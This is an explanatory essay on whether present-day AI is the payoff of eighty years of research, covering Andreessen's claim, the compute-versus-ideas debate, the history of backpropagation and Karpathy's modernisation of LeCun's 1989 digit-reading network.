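# Is Today's AI the Payoff of Decades of Research, and What Does That History Imply for Timelines?

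## The claim and the parts of a present-day model

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or proving a theorem. Researchers have worked on it since the 1940s, and for most of that time their programs were of little use outside the laboratory. Progress has been much faster since about 2012. Large neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, now hold conversations, write software and solve hard problems in mathematics and science. People who follow the field disagree about why progress sped up when it did. The answer matters for forecasts because the pace can only last if whatever drove it continues or something else replaces it.

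One popular answer is that eighty years of research are finally paying off. Marc Andreessen, who helped create the early web browser Mosaic and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued for this view in April 2026 on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, in the episode *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw*. He called AI an "80-year overnight success". The overnight success is ChatGPT and the systems that came after it, and the eighty years go back to a 1943 paper that described nerve cells as simple logical units. Andreessen thinks that everything now being built derives from that paper. Between the paper and ChatGPT, researchers built up what he called a "backlog" of ideas. For sixty or seventy years they argued over whether neural networks were the right design, and he considers that argument closed. He said the scientists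 misjudged the timing but were "fundamentally correct about what they were doing". Many of them, he said, worked for forty years, retired and died, and "never actually saw it work". He named Allen Newell and John McCarthy, two founders of the field.

Andreessen also argued that this time is different because the technology now works, although investors call "this time is different" the four most dangerous words in their trade. He granted that until the spring of 2025 a well-informed sceptic could still dismiss language models as pattern completion, able to write sonnets but no help in medicine or law. He thinks four breakthroughs have answered the sceptic: language models themselves; reasoning, which arrived with OpenAI's model o1 and the Chinese model R1; agents, such as OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer on its owner's behalf; and self-improvement, meaning AI that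 helps to develop better AI.

Andreessen has a financial stake in the outcome. One of the podcast's hosts named OpenAI and Thinking Machines, another AI developer, among his firm's investments. The firm's page for the episode, a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), links to a post in which he announces an investment in Cognition, which makes AI coding tools. These investments are a reason to check his argument, but not to reject it. Some of his history is also imprecise. He put the Dartmouth workshop, a founding event of the field, in 1955 and credited the National Science Foundation with the grant. The roboticist Rodney Brooks dates the workshop to 1956 and its proposal, which included a budget for the Rockefeller Foundation to fund, to August 1955. Andreessen's argument doesn't depend on either detail.

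### What a large model consists of

Whether the ideas in a present-day model are old depends on what is in one. The core is a neural network, a program made of simple connected units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. If the inputs are x₁ to xₙ and the strengths are w₁ to wₙ, the output is

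f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b is a constant and f might be, for instance, a rule that turns negative numbers into zero. The strengths are the network's weights, and a large model has many billions of them.

A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output was from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The units are arranged in layers, and later layers combine the features that earlier ones detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, gives the example of an image network whose first layers detect edges while deeper ones respond to whole faces. Most leading models use a layout called the transformer, which dates from 2017. Its "attention" mechanism gives more influence to the parts of the input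 that matter most, such as the words that determine the meaning of a sentence.

A language model gets most of its knowledge in the first stage of training, pretraining. Its developers gather an enormous amount of text, remove duplicates and some of the harmful material, and have the network predict the next fragment of text, over and over. The usual measure of its error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the fragment that came next. The error is zero when the network is certain and correct, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

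A model's compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run it. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications like those in the formula above. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the same survey on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. A machine that did a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to do that many.

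A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The rewards can come from people's judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks of whether the answer is right. Developers have used such automatic checks to train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without this training answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A model with the training, known as a reasoning model, tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each clue and settled on the bean. Writing out the steps uses more compute for each question.

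Automatic checking may make coding one of the easier things to train AI for, even if it is hard for people. A computer can test code and award the reward, which it cannot do in most of medicine, law or management. Andreessen said that if AI works in coding it will work in everything else, because coding is in many ways the hardest case. But the *International AI Safety Report* says it is unclear how far improvements will carry over to fields where data are scarcer and performance is harder to assess.

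An agent is a model plus software that lets it act. The software gives the model tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a command line, and runs it in a loop. The model produces a plan and a first action, the software carries out the action and feeds back the result, and the model produces the next action. Andreessen's recipe for an agent is a language model, a Unix shell (the program that executes typed commands), a file system, plain text files and a timer that activates the agent at intervals. He ranks this combination among the biggest advances in software design in decades. All of these parts except the model are common in computing, and several go back to the 1970s. So agents draw on old work, though much of it is not AI research.

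### Four claims in one

The phrase "80-year overnight success" packs together at least four claims, and any of them could be false while others are true.

1. The components of present models are old.
2. The old ideas explain the success, more than compute, data or recent ideas do.
3. A useful backlog remains, where "backlog" means the stock of published ideas that nobody has yet made to work at scale.
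4. The long build-up makes continued fast progress likely.

The age of the components is the easiest part to check, because publications are dated, but the answer depends on how broadly one defines a component. The idea of a machine made of artificial neurons dates from 1943, while the transformer dates from 2017. The answer also depends on whose ideas one counts. Newell and McCarthy, who Andreessen said died too soon, were best known for programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, which for decades was the main alternative to neural networks. If neural networks are the correct architecture, as Andreessen says, then much of the eighty years of research went into a different approach.

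The age of an idea also doesn't show that it caused the success of present models. Airliners have wheels, which are thousands of years old, but wheels don't explain flight. To show that old ideas explain the models' success, one would have to show that researchers could have achieved most of it with those ideas and without the recent ones, and explain why it happened in the 2010s and not in the 1970s. Andreessen calls what is happening an "unlock" of decades of research. He does not say directly what unlocked it, and if the answer is faster computers, his account becomes a rather different one.

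Even if old ideas explain the success, that doesn't mean any good ones are left. A backlog that built up over eighty years and was used up in ten would produce a decade of spectacular progress and then very little. During that decade, it would be hard to tell whether the supply of ideas was running out or being renewed. Andreessen's phrase "wellspring backlog" implies both a continuing source and a finite stock. Whether useful ideas remain depends on the present state of research, and the length of the wait is little evidence either way.

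The claim about continued progress is the one that matters for timelines. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as probabilities for different years. Forecasters most often choose artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, but definitions vary, which can shift a forecast by years. History alone does not give a short timeline, because eighty years of work before a success might mean that the hard part is over or, equally, that the problem is very hard and the rest will be slow too.

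Andreessen's confidence seems to rest less on the eighty years than on scaling laws, regularities by which models improve predictably as developers add compute and data. He compares them to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips double in power every couple of years. He argues that both are self-fulfilling predictions, because engineers and investors treat them as targets and work to meet them. That is plausible up to a point, but he also gave a counterexample from the 1990s, when people worked hard to meet a prediction that still failed. Internet traffic doubled every quarter in 1995 and 1996, and telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay cable, expecting that pace to continue. By 1998 and 1999 growth had slowed. The crash that followed destroyed some $2 trillion by his recollection, and the spare capacity took until about 2015 to fill.

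He thinks AI is safer because the buyers now are rich, established companies and because every chip earns revenue as soon as it goes into service. Those are good reasons to expect fewer bankruptcies, but they have less to do with how capable the models will become.

### A change in kind or in budget

According to the main rival to Andreessen's account, the ideas are old but the field lacked compute, and neural networks began to work when someone could afford to run them at sufficient size. In an early precedent from computing, Charles Babbage designed a programmable, general-purpose computer in the 1830s and 1840s, about a century before anyone had a working equivalent. Nielsen's *The 80-Year History of AI* recounts that Babbage never finished it, partly because the workshops of the time could not make parts precise enough and partly because he was difficult to work with.

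Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the image-recognition network AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that researchers in the 1990s had "pretty good ideas" but "the bottleneck was compute". Their computers allowed only very small demonstrations, he said, which convinced nobody.

The growth in compute has been large enough to support such an explanation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) cites an estimate by Sevilla and Roldan that the compute used to train leading systems doubled every six months over the preceding decade, compared with every two years under Moore's law. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies compute by about a million and the second by 32. Most of that gap, a factor of more than 30,000, has to come from buying more chips, running them for longer and designing them specially for neural networks, all of which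 cost money. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) attributed much of the decade's progress to "willingness to spend", as much as to more efficient hardware and software, and expected progress to slow. Its forecast is more than three years old and predates the reasoning models, but its point about spending still deserves attention, because a company can multiply its spending a thousandfold from a small sum but cannot do so many times over.

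Andreessen himself said something close to this. He told his hosts that if chips were ten times cheaper and ten times more plentiful, developers would put more into training and the models would be much better. It is hard to hold that view and also think compute is a minor factor.

Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget". They suspect that this question is more interesting than the usual story of a long preamble and a revolution around 2012, and they add that benchmark curves, which plot models' test scores over time, cannot settle it. Better methods and bigger budgets arrived in the same years, so a rising score could come from either. Separating their effects requires holding one fixed and changing the other, by running an old method on new machines or by giving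 old and new methods the same compute.

The main bottleneck may also have changed. Sutskever, who blames a lack of compute for the failures of the 1990s, does not think that more compute is the main thing missing now. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He pointed out that AlexNet needed two graphics chips and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he equates to roughly two chips of 2025. He also suggested that ideas are scarce, quoting a retort he had seen online to the Silicon Valley saying that ideas are cheap and execution is everything: if ideas are so cheap, why is nobody having any? He also has a stake in this view, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, far less than its largest competitors,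 and is betting on a different approach.

Patel objected that although the transformer took only a few dozen chips to invent, it did not become famous at once. Researchers came to rely on it because it kept working as compute increased. Sutskever agreed with that history. Patel then asked how a company with fifty ideas and less compute than its competitors would know which idea was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that his company had enough compute to convince itself and others, and that testing a new approach does not take the largest available computer.

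He may be right about that, but the objection also applies to Andreessen's backlog. Some ideas from the 1990s turned out well and others did not, and researchers had no reliable way to tell them apart with the computers of the time. On this view, compute was needed to identify the good ideas as well as to run them. If that is still true, the value of any remaining backlog depends on how much compute it takes to test the ideas in it.

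## Training by backpropagation, 1943 to 1986

Andreessen counts his eighty years from McCulloch and Pitts's *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, treated a nerve cell as a switch that either fires or does not. In their model a cell fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are active at once and none of its inhibitory inputs is. A cell with two excitatory inputs and a threshold of two computes "and". Lower the threshold to one and it computes "or". They showed how to build a large class of logical expressions out of such cells, and remarked that a network with a tape attached could compute anything a Turing machine can. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.)

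Somebody had to design each McCulloch-Pitts network by hand. McCulloch and Pitts's worked example was an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin for a moment, but cold if it stays there. They wrote each sensation as a logical formula over the signals from heat and cold receptors, then connected cells to match the formulas. The network learned nothing from examples, and they explicitly assumed that its structure "does not change with time". They did discuss learning, and showed that any network whose connections change is equivalent to a fixed network with loops. This kept their theorems valid but did not provide a way to make a network better at a task.

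The 1943 paper describes the basic unit of a present-day model but not the training, which took another four decades to reach the form developers now use.

### One layer that learns

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced a unit that learns, the perceptron, in 1958. It outputs y = 1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b is above zero, and y = 0 otherwise. After each example it compares y with the correct answer t and adjusts itself. In modern notation the rule is

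wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(t − y)xᵢ  and  b ← b + η(t − y)

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. If the answer was right, t − y is zero and nothing changes. If the unit output 0 and should have output 1, the weights on the active inputs go up, and in the opposite case they go down. Rosenblatt proved that if any setting of the weights classifies all the examples correctly, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

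For some very simple tasks no such setting exists. The best-known case is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit would have to meet four conditions:

- inputs (0, 0) must give 0, so b ≤ 0
- inputs (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0
- inputs (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0
- inputs (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the outer two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so the four conditions cannot all hold. Geometrically, no straight line separates the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the points (0, 0) and (1, 1).

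Adding one "hidden" unit between input and output solves the problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and it then sends −2 to an output unit that also receives the two inputs directly and has a threshold of 0.5. With one active input, the total is 1, so the output unit fires. With two, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it does not. Researchers knew this early. Olazaran's 1991 thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, which draws on interviews with many of the people involved, quotes a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of one layer. Hawkins added that nobody had found a general way to train the layers in between.

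### What *Perceptrons* proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons* in 1969, eight years after that review. They analysed a machine like Rosenblatt's, in which fixed detectors respond to parts of an image and a single layer of adjustable weights combines their outputs. They limited each detector to a small part of the image. Without some such limit, the theory would be trivial, because a single detector could take in the whole image and compute the answer alone.

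They then proved that two tasks cannot be done within the limit. The first is parity, deciding whether the number of lit points is odd or even, which extends exclusive-or to many inputs. It requires at least one detector to take input from the entire image. The second is connectedness, deciding whether a figure is all one piece. For this task, the number of points that a detector must take input from grows without bound as the image grows.

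A simplified version of the second proof assumes that each detector covers only a small circle. It starts with a long figure in two pieces. A certain change at the left end would join the pieces, and so would a certain change at the right end, but making both changes leaves two pieces. No detector covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the total add up. If each change alone pushes the total above the threshold, both together push it higher still, and the machine outputs "connected" when the figure is not. This is exclusive-or again, with the changes at the two ends as its inputs.

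Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people can't do these things at a glance either. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. That was a fair point about models of human vision, but it didn't help anyone who wanted a useful machine.

None of the theorems concerned networks in which several layers learn. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" to such networks, and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement. Many readers drew the stronger conclusion that neural networks in general had failed. Olazaran argued in a later article that this "official" reading owed a good deal to the rise of rule-based, or symbolic, AI, which by then had the laboratories and the funding. Consistent with that shift, researchers cited neural-network work much less often than symbolic work in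 the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Conjoined Twins*, a Communications of the ACM column on the history of computing. But the book can't have started the decline, because some of the leading groups were already giving up on neural networks by the mid-1960s.

### Blame in the hidden layers

Researchers gave up because they did not know how to train networks with hidden units. The training examples supply the right answer for a network's output, but no one knows what a hidden unit's output should have been. When the network makes a mistake, it is therefore unclear which of the earlier weights contributed to it, or how much.

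Rosenblatt tried to send error signals backwards with rules of thumb, and in 1962 he named this a "back-propagating error correction procedure". He admitted that he had no quantitative theory of how such systems would perform. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford came closer. They trained a single unit by gradient descent, which shifts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. They measured the squared error before the threshold turned the sum into a yes or no. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training two adjustable layers. He moved on to antennas that suppress interference, and engineers elsewhere used his one-unit rule to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

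The threshold was the main obstacle. A step function is flat except where it jumps, so a slight change to a weight that feeds a hidden unit usually changes nothing downstream. The slope is then zero, and gradient descent has no direction to move in. The solution is to replace the step with a smooth curve, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rises gradually from −1 to 1. This change looks small, and in the essay *backstory of backpropagation*, Yuxi Liu asks why the pioneers tried nearly everything else. The two explanations Liu favors are bad luck and the belief, taken from neuroscience and from McCulloch and Pitts, that real neurons only signal 0 or 1. If the second explanation is right, the McCulloch and Pitts paper, from which Andreessen dates the field's success, also helped to delay that success.

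### Backpropagation on two weights

With smooth units the calculation is short. Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output:

y = w₂ · tanh(w₁ · x)

Let x = 1, let both weights be 0.5, and let the target t be 1. The forward pass computes the output and the error:

- hidden value: h = tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.462
- output: y = 0.5 × 0.462 ≈ 0.231
- error: E = ½(y − t)² = ½(−0.769)² ≈ 0.296

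The backward pass starts from the error and applies the chain rule of calculus, by which the effect of one quantity on another through a series of steps is the product of the effects at each step:

- effect of the output on the error: ∂E/∂y = y − t ≈ −0.769
- effect of w₂: ∂E/∂w₂ = (y − t) · h ≈ −0.769 × 0.462 ≈ −0.355
- effect of the hidden value: ∂E/∂h = (y − t) · w₂ ≈ −0.769 × 0.5 ≈ −0.384
- effect of w₁: ∂E/∂w₁ = ∂E/∂h · (1 − h²) · x ≈ −0.384 × 0.786 ≈ −0.302

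The factor 1 − h² is the slope of tanh at that point. Rosenblatt and Widrow lacked the third line, which assigns the hidden unit a share of the error even though the examples never specify what that unit should do. Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. Raising each weight by a tenth of the size of its gradient gives w₂ ≈ 0.536 and w₁ ≈ 0.530. The output rises to about 0.260 and the error falls to about 0.274.

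In a larger network a hidden unit feeds many others and collects blame from all of them. If δₖ is the blame of unit k, wₖⱼ the weight from unit j to unit k, and f′(aⱼ) the slope of unit j's curve at its current input, then

δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) · Σₖ wₖⱼδₖ

Each layer needs only the values from the layer after it, so a single sweep from back to front covers the whole network.

The method is practical because that sweep takes little computation. The obvious alternative is to nudge one weight, run the network again, see whether the error falls, and go on to the next weight, which takes n + 1 runs for n weights. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the mathematician Phil Wolfe's observation that computing a function together with all its derivatives usually takes about 1.5 times as much work as computing the function alone, however many variables it has. At that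 ratio, one training step for a model with a billion weights takes less work than two runs, instead of a billion runs. The main drawback is memory use, because the backward pass needs intermediate values from the forward pass, as the gradients above needed h.

### The separate discoveries

The chain rule goes back to Leibniz in 1676, and several people independently worked out part or all of backpropagation. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) makes the fullest case for the early contributors. Jürgen Schmidhuber runs an AI laboratory in Switzerland, and his group's work features prominently in his account. He acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest but says he has a duty to document the history.

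By his account, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, had networks with many learning layers in 1965. They added one layer at a time, fitted it by regression, and used separate test data to prune the units that did not help. A 1971 paper described a network with eight layers. Their method stayed in use for decades, but it never trained all the layers together, so earlier layers could not be adjusted to suit later ones.

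Shun'ichi Amari proposed in 1967 to train all the layers at once by gradient descent. He and his student Saito trained a five-layer network with two adjustable layers, which learned to separate classes that no straight line could divide. Their approach was very close to the modern one, but Schmidhuber rates backpropagation as generally more efficient. He also estimates that computation cost billions of times more then than it does now.

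Engineers who planned flight paths and other controlled processes used a related method even earlier. *Who invented backpropagation?* (Schmidhuber, 2014) lists work by Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961, among others. These engineers computed how an early control setting affects the final result by passing derivatives back from each stage to the one before. Their procedures did not handle connections that skip stages, or save computation where most connections are absent. More importantly for the history, they were not trying to train neural networks.

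Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, published the general algorithm behind backpropagation in his master's thesis of 1970. He wanted to know how rounding errors build up in a long computation, so he needed to calculate how every intermediate result affects the final one. Griewank reports that the idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. The method is now called the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, and the standard software for training neural networks relies on it. The thesis made no reference to neural networks, as Schmidhuber notes in his own survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). It was also in Finnish, and Linnainmaa did not promote the method as an efficient way to compute gradients. He published some of the results in English in 1976, but they drew little attention until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Linnainmaa may not have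 been the first to use the technique, since Griewank credits a chemical engineer, Ostrowski, with using it about five years before him.

Paul Werbos had both the method and the idea of using it to train neural networks. As a doctoral student at Harvard in the early 1970s, he wanted to train networks with several layers and saw that this required smooth units. He later recalled taking the idea to Minsky, who answered that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator" and that no one would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. His thesis committee first doubted that the method would work, and when he simplified it, they called it "too trivial and simple to be worthy of a Harvard Ph.D. thesis". He eventually used it to fit a model of nationalism and political communication, and received his doctorate in 1974. In 1981 he presented a paper, published the following year, that pointed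 to networks of units working in parallel. This account rests mostly on Werbos's own recollections, but Minsky partly confirmed it. Without being asked about Werbos, Minsky told Olazaran that someone had thought of backpropagation early on, and he agreed at once when Olazaran suggested Werbos's name. Minsky still thought it "not a good discovery", because it took some 100,000 repetitions and could get stuck at a solution that was only locally optimal.

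David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered backpropagation in 1982. He had read *Perceptrons* and Rosenblatt, and he started from Widrow and Hoff's rule for training one layer. He treated the hidden units as linear, worked out how to train them, and then restored their smooth curves. His colleague Geoffrey Hinton told him it would fail, for much the same reason Minsky gave, and spent more than a year on a rival design called the Boltzmann machine. When that stalled, Hinton asked his research group for a volunteer to program backpropagation. Nobody wanted to, so he wrote it himself in a weekend. An early test used a network with eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs. It had to reproduce at the output whichever input was on, which required learning a code that could represent eight possibilities with three units. Hinton did not find the binary code he expected in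 the weights, and concluded that the method was not much good. He then saw that the error was zero, which meant the network had learned a different code that worked.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation in 1986. David Parker and Yann LeCun independently arrived at similar methods at about the same time. The 1986 paper was not the first to describe the method, and it did not cite the earlier inventors. But its experiments showed that hidden units could learn useful features that no one had specified, and its readers were ready to try the method.

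### The argument over credit

Schmidhuber disputes the usual account, in which Minsky and Papert showed in a 1969 book that simple networks were too limited, research stopped, and a new generation solved the problem in the 1980s. He says that Ivakhnenko and Lapa had solved it four years before the book, that Amari had solved it too, and that research continued through the 1970s, especially outside the English-speaking world. He also accuses several researchers of republishing backpropagation in the 1980s without citing its inventors, and of still not citing them in later surveys, after they had had time to learn of the earlier work.

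The quarrel became public again after Hinton received the 2019 Honda Prize. Schmidhuber objected that the prize credited Hinton with inventing backpropagation. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reported Hinton's reply on Reddit: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." In a 1995 interview, Rumelhart had described the versions of backpropagation as independent discoveries and allowed that "maybe we should have done better scholarship". He said that he believed Amari's work, but that Amari "didn't do anything with it".

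A more substantial reply is that an algorithm is only part of a discovery. LeCun wrote in 1988 that control theorists had used backpropagation long before, but that its interpretation for neural networks was recent: "The concepts are new, if not the algorithm." Liu distinguishes priority (who came first) from paternity (whose work others built on). By those criteria, Linnainmaa has only priority, Rumelhart only paternity, and Werbos both. The verdict on Werbos is the least certain, because he believes his idea reached the others by word of mouth, but Rumelhart firmly denied having heard of him, and Olazaran found no way to settle the question.

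Schmidhuber seems right about the dates and the missing citations. His claim that the problem was already solved in the 1960s is harder to accept as it stands. Rosenblatt and Widrow were stuck on it at the time, and as far as the record shows, no work from Kyiv or Tokyo had reached them.

### What was missing after 1970

It is uncontested that the backpropagation algorithm existed by 1970 but did not catch on until 1986. This delay matters most for the claim that today's AI is the payoff of old research, because it shows that something other than the algorithm was missing.

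Compute, the obvious explanation for the delay, does not fully account for it. Schmidhuber estimates that the price of compute fell about a thousandfold between 1970 and 1985, and Minsky said that the machines of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. But Papert told Olazaran that the experiments of 1986 were tiny and would run on a home computer: "Anybody could have done them without much funding even in the 1960s." His estimate may be generous, since he was playing down a result that reflected badly on his book. But from 1982 Rumelhart and Hinton had both the method and adequate computers, and they neglected the method for about two years because they expected it to fail. Cheap machines probably helped indirectly, by making it easier to try doubtful ideas. Werbos had to enrol in a computing course to get any computer time, whereas Hinton could test an idea he disliked over a weekend.

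Disbelief and poor communication between fields therefore explain much of the first delay. This weakens the view that researchers drew on a backlog of ideas when the time came. Rumelhart worked out the algorithm independently of Linnainmaa's and Werbos's theses, and the 1986 paper would probably have appeared in much the same form without them. He did draw on older work by Rosenblatt and Widrow, but that work had failed at the problem backpropagation solved. A large stock of published ideas is less useful than it seems if finding the right one takes longer than reinventing it.

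Backpropagation was famous by 1986, but its use in deep networks was still delayed. Until about 2010, many researchers believed that networks with many layers needed a special preliminary stage of training before backpropagation would work on them. In 2010, Schmidhuber's group skipped that stage and trained deep networks on new graphics chips with plain backpropagation, by then forty years old. They set a record on a standard test of reading handwritten digits. Schmidhuber has been especially insistent that the ideas are old, but he uses the heading "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" for a later section of his history.

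## A digit reader from 1989, retrained in 2022

Research on handwritten digits also includes something close to a controlled experiment on the effects of ideas and hardware. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories built a neural network that read handwritten American postal codes. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, rebuilt it and then added methods that had since become standard. In *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he said he wanted to know how much algorithms, data and compute had each contributed to the progress.

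The network suits the purpose because it differs from later ones mainly in size. It is the earliest practical application Karpathy knows of in which backpropagation sets all the weights.

### How the network reads a digit

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) used 9,298 digits from mail that had passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. Contractors had already found the zip codes and separated the digits. The group shrank each digit to a 16 by 16 grid of grey values, trained the network on 7,291 of them and kept the other 2,007 for testing.

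The simplest design would connect every unit in the first hidden layer to all 256 pixels. It would have too many weights for so few examples, and it would have to learn what a stroke looks like separately for every position in the image. A convolutional network avoids both problems. Each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, here 5 by 5 pixels, and units at different positions share the same 25 weights. If x is the image and w the shared weights, the unit in row r and column c outputs

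h(r, c) = f( Σᵢ Σⱼ w(i, j) · x(2r + i, 2c + j) + b(r, c) )

where i and j run over the patch, b is a constant for that unit and f is a tanh curve. The 2s mean that neighbouring units take patches two pixels apart. If the weights respond to a vertical edge, say, the grid of outputs shows where in the image the vertical edges are. Such a grid is called a feature map.

The first layer has 12 feature maps of 8 by 8 units. It has 19,968 connections but only 1,068 adjustable numbers, because many connections share the same number. The second layer has 12 smaller maps, which combine patches from the first layer's maps. The third layer has 30 units connected to the whole second layer, and the output layer has ten units, one for each digit. The whole network has 9,760 adjustable numbers.

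Much of this layout came from Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 "neocognitron", which LeCun and colleagues cite. The same group's companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), describes a version that alternates feature maps with layers that average over neighbouring positions, and calls this arrangement "reminiscent of the Neocognitron". The main difference was that Fukushima's network learned without labels, while LeCun's used backpropagation.

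Training took 23 passes through the examples and three days on a Sun workstation. That was quick for the time. A speech network with less than a third as many connections had needed 18 days on a small supercomputer. The digit reader's training used roughly tens of billions of FLOP, about a million billion times less than the largest training runs of 2025. The trained network misread 102 of the 2,007 test digits, or 5.0%.

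The group also tried an ordinary network with one hidden layer, in which every unit was connected to every pixel. It had slightly more weights than the convolutional network and the same training data, and it misread 8.1%. The convolutional design cut errors by more than a third. But it also used about six times as many connections, and therefore more calculation for each image, so even this early comparison doesn't entirely separate the effect of the design from that of the extra computation.

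### Adding the later methods one at a time

Karpathy could not copy the original exactly, because the paper leaves out some details and he believed the postal digits were lost. He simulated them with MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits that LeCun and others assembled later. He shrank its images to 16 by 16 pixels and drew as many for training and testing as the original had used. Training had taken three days in 1989, but it took 90 seconds on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. His copy made 82 test errors, fewer than the original's 102.

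He then made four changes, each on top of the ones before, without enlarging the network or the set of training images.

| Version | Passes through the training images | Training errors (of 7,291) | Test errors (of 2,007) | Test error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 45 | 82 | 4.09% |
| New loss function | 23 | 0 | 87 | 4.38% |
| New optimiser | 23 | 0 | 72 | 3.59% |
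| Data augmentation | 60 | 123 | 43 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and ReLU | 80 | 106 | 32 | 1.59% |

The loss function is the measure of error that training reduces. In 1989 it was the squared difference between each output and its target of +1 or −1. Karpathy converted the outputs to probabilities and used −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer, as is now usual for language models. The new version got every training image right but did slightly worse on the test. This is overfitting, in which a network learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of what they have in common.

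Karpathy changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, from plain gradient descent to AdamW. AdamW adapts the step size for each weight and limits overfitting by shrinking the weights a little. For data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the examples, he shifted the images by up to one pixel. He also added dropout, which set a random quarter of a layer's inputs to zero at each training step so that the network could not depend too heavily on any of them. Along with dropout, he replaced the tanh curves with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero. ReLU had made little difference without dropout.

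Together the changes cut the errors from 82 to 32, about 60%. After that he found no more easy gains. He also tried a tiny transformer with about as many weights and as much computation as the 1989 network, but it did worse than the convolutional design.

More data helped too. With 50,000 training images, about seven times as many, the 1989 network made 54 errors and the modernised one 24.

Karpathy concluded that the basic recipe had hardly changed in 33 years, while image datasets had grown by a factor of about 100 million, measured in pixels, and networks by a factor of a million. Someone with the knowledge of 2022 could have improved the 1989 system a good deal, but further gains would have required a bigger computer. He predicted that if the same pattern holds until 2055, the networks of that year will be much like those of 2022 but ten million times larger, and anyone will be able to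 train a leading model of 2022 at home in about a minute.

### What the 60% leaves out

The ideas needed more compute. The final version made 80 passes through the training images instead of 23, which would have turned three days on the 1989 workstation into nearly twelve. The run with more data made a hundred passes through 50,000 images, or five million presentations. That is 30 times the original number and would have taken about three months on the old machine. Because compute wasn't held constant, the 82, 54 and 32 errors don't show the separate effects of data and ideas.

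Some of the ideas arrived well before 2022. Training on shifted images brought the largest single improvement, cutting errors from 72 to 43, more than half of the total gain. *The MNIST Database*, a page on LeCun's website, describes experiments from the 1990s with shifted, scaled and skewed copies of the training digits, though Karpathy had wondered whether such data augmentation was a more recent invention.

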